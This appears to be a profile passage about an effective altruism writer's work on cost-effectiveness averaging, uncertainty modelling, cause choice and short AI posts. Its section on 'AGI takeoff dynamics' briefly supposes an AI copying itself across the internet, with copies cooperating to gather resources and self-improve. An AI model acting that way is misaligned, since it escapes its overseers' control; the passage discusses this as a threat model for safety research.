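How CEA measures success may matter as much as what it calls its approach. In 2026 it most wants to increase the number of people in the later stages of its "engagement funnel", because it thinks this best reflects the impact people have. Between 2018 and 2021, CEA judged the local groups it funded mainly by examples of members who went on to potentially high-impact jobs. The manager of those grants now considers this a mistake. It gave organisers a reason to steer members towards jobs that CEA would recognise, even while offering them open-ended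 careers advice. The manager finds it hard to tell how much effect this had.

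## Writing on cost-effectiveness, cause choice and AI

Much of Arad's own work at EA Israel also involved measuring impact. According to EA Israel, the startup Arad assessed with Yuval Ginor monitored water quality. Neither of them seems to have published the method or the result.

An older Forum post by Arad, *Zzapp Malaria, an Israel-based (for-profit) startup recently won the grand prize* (June 2021), gives some idea of why for-profit startups are hard to assess. Zzapp's mosquito-control software uses satellite images and maps to find stagnant water close to people, and a phone app then guides field workers to the water to treat it. Arad wondered whether EA Israel could help Zzapp, perhaps with recruiting, but first wanted to know how cost-effective its work was. Arad guessed that this should be calculated from a government's point of view, but was unsure what framework suited a for-profit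 company, and nobody replied. A charity's donors can compare their donations with the lives saved, but it is less clear whose money to count for a company, since customers pay for the work and investors may get their money back.

Arad's later posts on cost-effectiveness deal with the more basic problem of how to take an average when the cost or the effect is uncertain.

### Two ways to average a cost

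A cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much good a project does per unit of money spent. Nobody knows the effect in advance, so analysts often use its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a $1,000 project will save either one life or four, with equal probability. The cost per life saved is then either $1,000 or $250, which averages $625. But the project saves 2.5 lives on average, and $1,000 divided by 2.5 is $400 per life.

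A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed sum should use the $400 figure. Funding 100 such projects would cost $100,000 and save about 250 lives. The $625 figure suits the much rarer donor who has promised to save a fixed number of lives and will pay whatever that costs.

Arad explained the difference in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* (2023), where E stands for expected value. Their example is a project with a fixed cost that produces either 1 or 10 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, each worth a year in full health) with equal probability. If the project costs $1,000, the average of the two possible costs per QALY is $550. But the expected benefit is 5.5 QALYs, at about $182 each, so averaging the costs makes the project look about three times as expensive as it is.

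Averaging the cost per life always makes an uncertain project look worse than it should, because E(1/X) is larger than 1/E(X) for any uncertain positive quantity X.

The gap also grows with the uncertainty. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* includes a calculation for the lognormal distribution, which analysts often use for quantities that cannot be negative but might turn out to be very large. The logarithm of such a quantity follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and its expected value is

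E(X) = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Taking 1/X only changes the sign of the logarithm. So 1/X is also lognormal, with −μ in place of μ:

E(1/X) = e^(−μ + σ²/2).

Dividing this by 1/E(X) gives e^(σ²). When σ is 0.5, the average cost per life is about 28% too high. When σ is 1, it is 2.7 times what it should be. A σ of 1 means being 90% sure that the project will save between, say, 1 and 27 lives, which is a lot of uncertainty but not an absurd amount for a new project.

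A commenter, JoshuaBlake, mentioned a worse case. Any chance that a project will achieve nothing makes its average cost per life infinite or undefined, and many projects have such a chance.

It is easy to average the wrong thing, and Arad once made a similar mistake in the exchange about test scores. But Arad's post gives no example of a real analysis that went badly wrong in this way. Arad wrote that they still wanted to add real examples and a discussion of how GiveWell uses cost per effect.

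### When the cost is uncertain too

Arad's examples keep the cost fixed. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that when the cost varies, averaging the effect per dollar can also mislead, because it gives too much weight to outcomes in which the project spends little.

For example, suppose a project is equally likely to cost $1,000 and save one life or to cost $100,000 and save nobody. The average of the two ratios is one life per $2,000. But a funder who backed many such projects would spend an average of $50,500 per project to save half a life, or $101,000 per life. MichaelStJules therefore thought one should usually divide the expected effect by the expected cost. Otherwise, even a project that does harm on average might look worth funding.

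Stan Pinsent had held the same view but now had doubts. Pinsent imagined giving $100 to one of two malaria charities. Charity A buys bednets for $1 each, while charity B will pay either $0.50 or $1.50 each, with equal probability. Charity A would buy 100 nets, and charity B would buy either 200 or about 67, an average of 133. Yet the expected price of a net is $1 at both charities, so Pinsent thought MichaelStJules's method would rate them equally.

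MichaelStJules answered that the cost here is fixed at $100. Dividing the expected number of nets by $100 also favours charity B. MichaelStJules mistakenly added that someone who needed exactly 100 nets would pay more on average at charity B. That person would pay either $50 or $150, which averages $100, the same as at charity A.

Arad suggested that MichaelStJules was using "cost" to mean the total amount spent, while Pinsent was using it to mean the price of each unit. This seems to explain most of their disagreement. Arad also thought that people should use cost-effectiveness mainly to decide where to spend the next dollar, by estimating how much more good each project would do with it and choosing the one with the largest gain.

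Lorenzo Buonanno, the Forum moderator, had written about the same problem a year earlier and had since moved the other way, from dividing the expected effect by the expected cost to averaging the effect per unit of cost. Several smart people Buonanno asked for advice gave somewhat contradictory answers. Buonanno took comfort in how rarely costs vary by a factor of ten or more. MichaelStJules's rule still seems safer, because it gives the same answer as the alternative when total spending is fixed and a better answer when spending varies.

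Arad agreed with Buonanno that the subject was "surprisingly delicate and nonintuitive", called their own examples too technical, and invited others to write better versions.

### Chance and ignorance

Ten days before that post, Arad published a draft on cost-effectiveness analyses (CEAs), *Epistemic and Statistical Uncertainty in CEAs* (2023). Statistical uncertainty comes from chance, as with the number of heads in ten coin flips. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as with the number of coins people flipped yesterday.

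Both matter when someone uses the results of a randomised trial. A large, well-run trial can show how much a treatment's effect varies within a population. If a charity then offers the treatment to the same population, chance will still affect the results, but there is little left to learn about the effect. If the trial took place in the countryside and the charity works in a city, someone also has to make an educated guess about how well the treatment will work there.

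The distinction affects how analysts should build their models. Programs such as Guesstimate and Squiggle run a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, then show the range of answers. Arad thought this range should generally show the analyst's uncertainty about a project's expected cost-effectiveness, not ordinary luck. If charities generally have a 60% chance of success, the analyst should multiply the benefit by 0.6 instead of making the charity fail in 40% of the runs. An analyst who is unsure about the 60% can use a range of probabilities. Multiplying by the probability also removes some of the zeros that JoshuaBlake worried about.

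Arad's example of epistemic uncertainty is a charity that campaigns to regulate hat sizes in summer. Its work is cost-effective only if no such regulations exist, and the analyst has not yet checked. The program should assume that they exist in some runs and that they don't in others. The boundary between chance and epistemic uncertainty is less clear in practice than in these examples. Someone who investigates a particular charity might find out why it is likely to fail, which would show that some of the apparent chance was a lack of knowledge.

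Arad was less sure what to do with published results. If a study found an average effect of 2.3, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.9, Arad would model uncertainty about the average and ignore the variation between individuals. The analyst needs a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, whereas a confidence interval comes from a procedure that would include the true value about 90% of the time if researchers repeated the study many times. Arad guessed that the two ranges would often be similar. Arad did not yet know how best to allow for the possibility that the result would not hold elsewhere.

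Arad offered to write a fuller version if readers were interested. Arad does not seem to have written one, but applied the distinction to bednets in *In Cost-Effectiveness Analyses, when should we take the Expected Value?* (2024). In the example, two producers make equally good nets. NetCo's nets vary in cost but reliably average $1. SleepWell's nets will all cost the same, but the company does not yet know how much, and the expected cost is also $1.

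Someone buying a fixed number of nets should expect to pay the same at either seller. But suppose a charity has $1 million to spend. At NetCo, the cheap and expensive nets balance out, so the charity gets about a million nets. At SleepWell, one price applies to the whole order. In Arad's deliberately silly example, that price is equally likely to be $0.01 or $1.99, so the charity gets either 100 million nets or about 500,000, an average of just over 50 million. Even if the higher price were $199,999, the average would still be about 50 million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance of paying one cent per net.

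Ben Millwood replied that much depends on whether one assumes an average of one dollar per net or one net per dollar. An estimate cannot be symmetrical around both. Arad agreed. If the charity expected SleepWell to supply an average of one net per dollar, the two producers would be equally good. SleepWell's huge advantage therefore comes from how Arad described the uncertainty, and a real buyer would first need to ask whether anyone could make a net for one cent.

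The post breaks off before giving the formula for a case like NetCo's. In a footnote, Arad considered whether it might be rational to avoid epistemic uncertainty in particular, but had a hunch that one should generally reward it, because people can learn more and change their plans.

On the same day, Arad published *Open Questions in Cost-Effectiveness Modeling* (2024), an unfinished list that they hoped could lead to something like a roadmap. They asked whether analyses that use ranges are more accurate than those that use single numbers, and by how much. They also asked how much the choice of distribution matters, how to allow for mistakes in the model itself, and how donors who dislike risk should divide their money between projects.

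Arad added four questions from a draft research agenda by the Global Priorities Institute. They concern how to count effects on people other than the direct recipients, how to compare longer lives with better ones, which measure of health or wellbeing to use, and how cost-effectiveness varies within and between causes. Research on the last question could help settle how much there is to gain from a cause-first strategy.

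### Learning to care about a cause

In October 2022, Arad published a post called "Strange Love", about people who accept the arguments for a cause but feel little for those it would help. The ideas were Arad's, and they hired Amber Dawn Ace to help with the writing.

Their main example is Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, who was sceptical when he first heard about a proposed charity for shrimp. He then learned that people farm 350 billion shrimp a year for food. He thought that with numbers that large, even a tiny chance that shrimp can suffer was worth taking seriously. He still felt little for them until he visited a shrimp farm. He now has a shrimp tattooed on his arm and runs the Shrimp Welfare Project.

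Arad tried something similar as a personal challenge and found it surprisingly easy. It was enough to learn more about shrimp and how they suffer, for example when farmers remove their eyes. Ace and Arad also suggested watching videos, meditating, and reading or writing fiction about people in the far future.

They acknowledged that people do not need to feel strongly about every cause they support, and that emotions can lead to bad choices. But they thought matching feelings to beliefs could make decisions easier, increase motivation and help people understand others in the movement. They did not discuss what happens if the original argument turns out to be wrong. Someone who has worked hard to care about shrimp may find it harder to switch causes, which could add to the lock-in Arad worried about the following year.

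Arad's donations now go to animal welfare. In an undated comment, one of their latest as of November 2026, Arad asked how some work on animal welfare fitted with the long-term goal of abolishing the use of animals. They seem to have been thinking of the argument that better conditions make farming more acceptable and so delay its end. Arad found it hard to think of a version of this argument that they believed, and expected instead that regulation and other action would keep raising the lowest standard of welfare people accept.

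In another undated comment from about the same time, Arad questioned how useful it is to compare causes when donors already have strong preferences. They suspected that most donors, even within effective altruism, are much less willing to support whatever cause the evidence favors than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy. They added that new donors may also have particular views about AI progress. In Arad's view, the value of a research question therefore depends on what these donors are open to and whom they trust to decide for them. Arad still wanted researchers to be ready for donors who were willing to rethink basic ethical questions.

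This limits cause prioritization in practice, but perhaps less than it seems, because a comparison that persuades only a few donors could still do a lot of good if they have large sums to give.

### Posts on AI

Arad's posts on AI are short and mostly tentative. In *A new proposal for regulating AI in the EU* (2021), Arad shared a BBC article about the European Commission's draft rules. The rules would have banned systems for social scoring and indiscriminate surveillance, among others, but exempted military uses. A commenter, Charlotte, linked to the official text to replace a leaked one, and warned that the Council and the European Parliament could still change the details. Arad corrected the post and said they had hoped someone more knowledgeable would join in.

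Six months later, in *An ML safety insurance company* (2021), Arad asked why leading AI companies would spend money to make machine learning (ML) systems safe, and how anyone could check that they did it properly. Working on current systems might give safety experts the credentials to influence more important ones later.

Arad first considered an approval stamp from a strong safety team, but doubted that the public would care about or understand it. A rival could also offer a stamp that was easier to get. Governments could make approval compulsory, but Arad was sceptical that they could agree on this worldwide or build good enough teams. The third idea was for the safety team to act as an insurer against lawsuits, perhaps starting with self-driving cars and discrimination, so that it would lose money if it approved something unsafe.

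Arad identified the main weakness, which is that after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue, and no insurer could pay for the harm anyway. One reader objected that insurance might encourage companies to take more risks. An insurer can counter this by charging careless customers more, but only if it can tell who they are.

Other people later took up similar ideas, though nothing suggests that they got them from Arad. L Rudolf L and Florence (2024), in *Investigating an insurance-for-AI startup*, described spending a month on a plan for such a company. They talked to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers, then decided not to continue, although they still found the idea very promising. The following July, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched with a plan that combined insurance with a safety certificate, much like Arad's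 first and third ideas together. Startup founders had mixed reactions to the certificate, as Konrad (2025) reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*

In July 2023, Arad published "AGI Takeoff dynamics", about what might happen soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Such a system might improve itself, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion", or make many copies of itself, which Arad called a "quantity explosion".

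Arad took the comparison from the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, who theorised that for most of history parents gained more from having more children than from educating them better, and that modern growth began when this changed. An AI system might face a similar choice. Improving itself could require a lot of specialised computing power and data, and might damage it or change its goals. It might therefore copy itself across the internet first, and the copies could then work together to get resources and improve themselves.

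If so, containing AI systems and aligning the kinds that people already build might matter more at first than theories about ideal rational agents. Arad drafted some mathematical models with guidance from the economist Niki Kotsenko, but they only vaguely resembled the growth theory. Arad asked whether the distinction was useful and whether the research could affect safety work, and got no replies. More copies can do more research, so the two kinds of growth could easily happen together, and the distinction is mainly useful for asking which would come first.

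One of Arad's latest comments as of November 2026 is about AI models for biology. It was probably a response to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, which includes questions about what makes these models more capable and whether general-purpose AI will replace them. Arad suggested also evaluating each model individually to help its creators make decisions about it.
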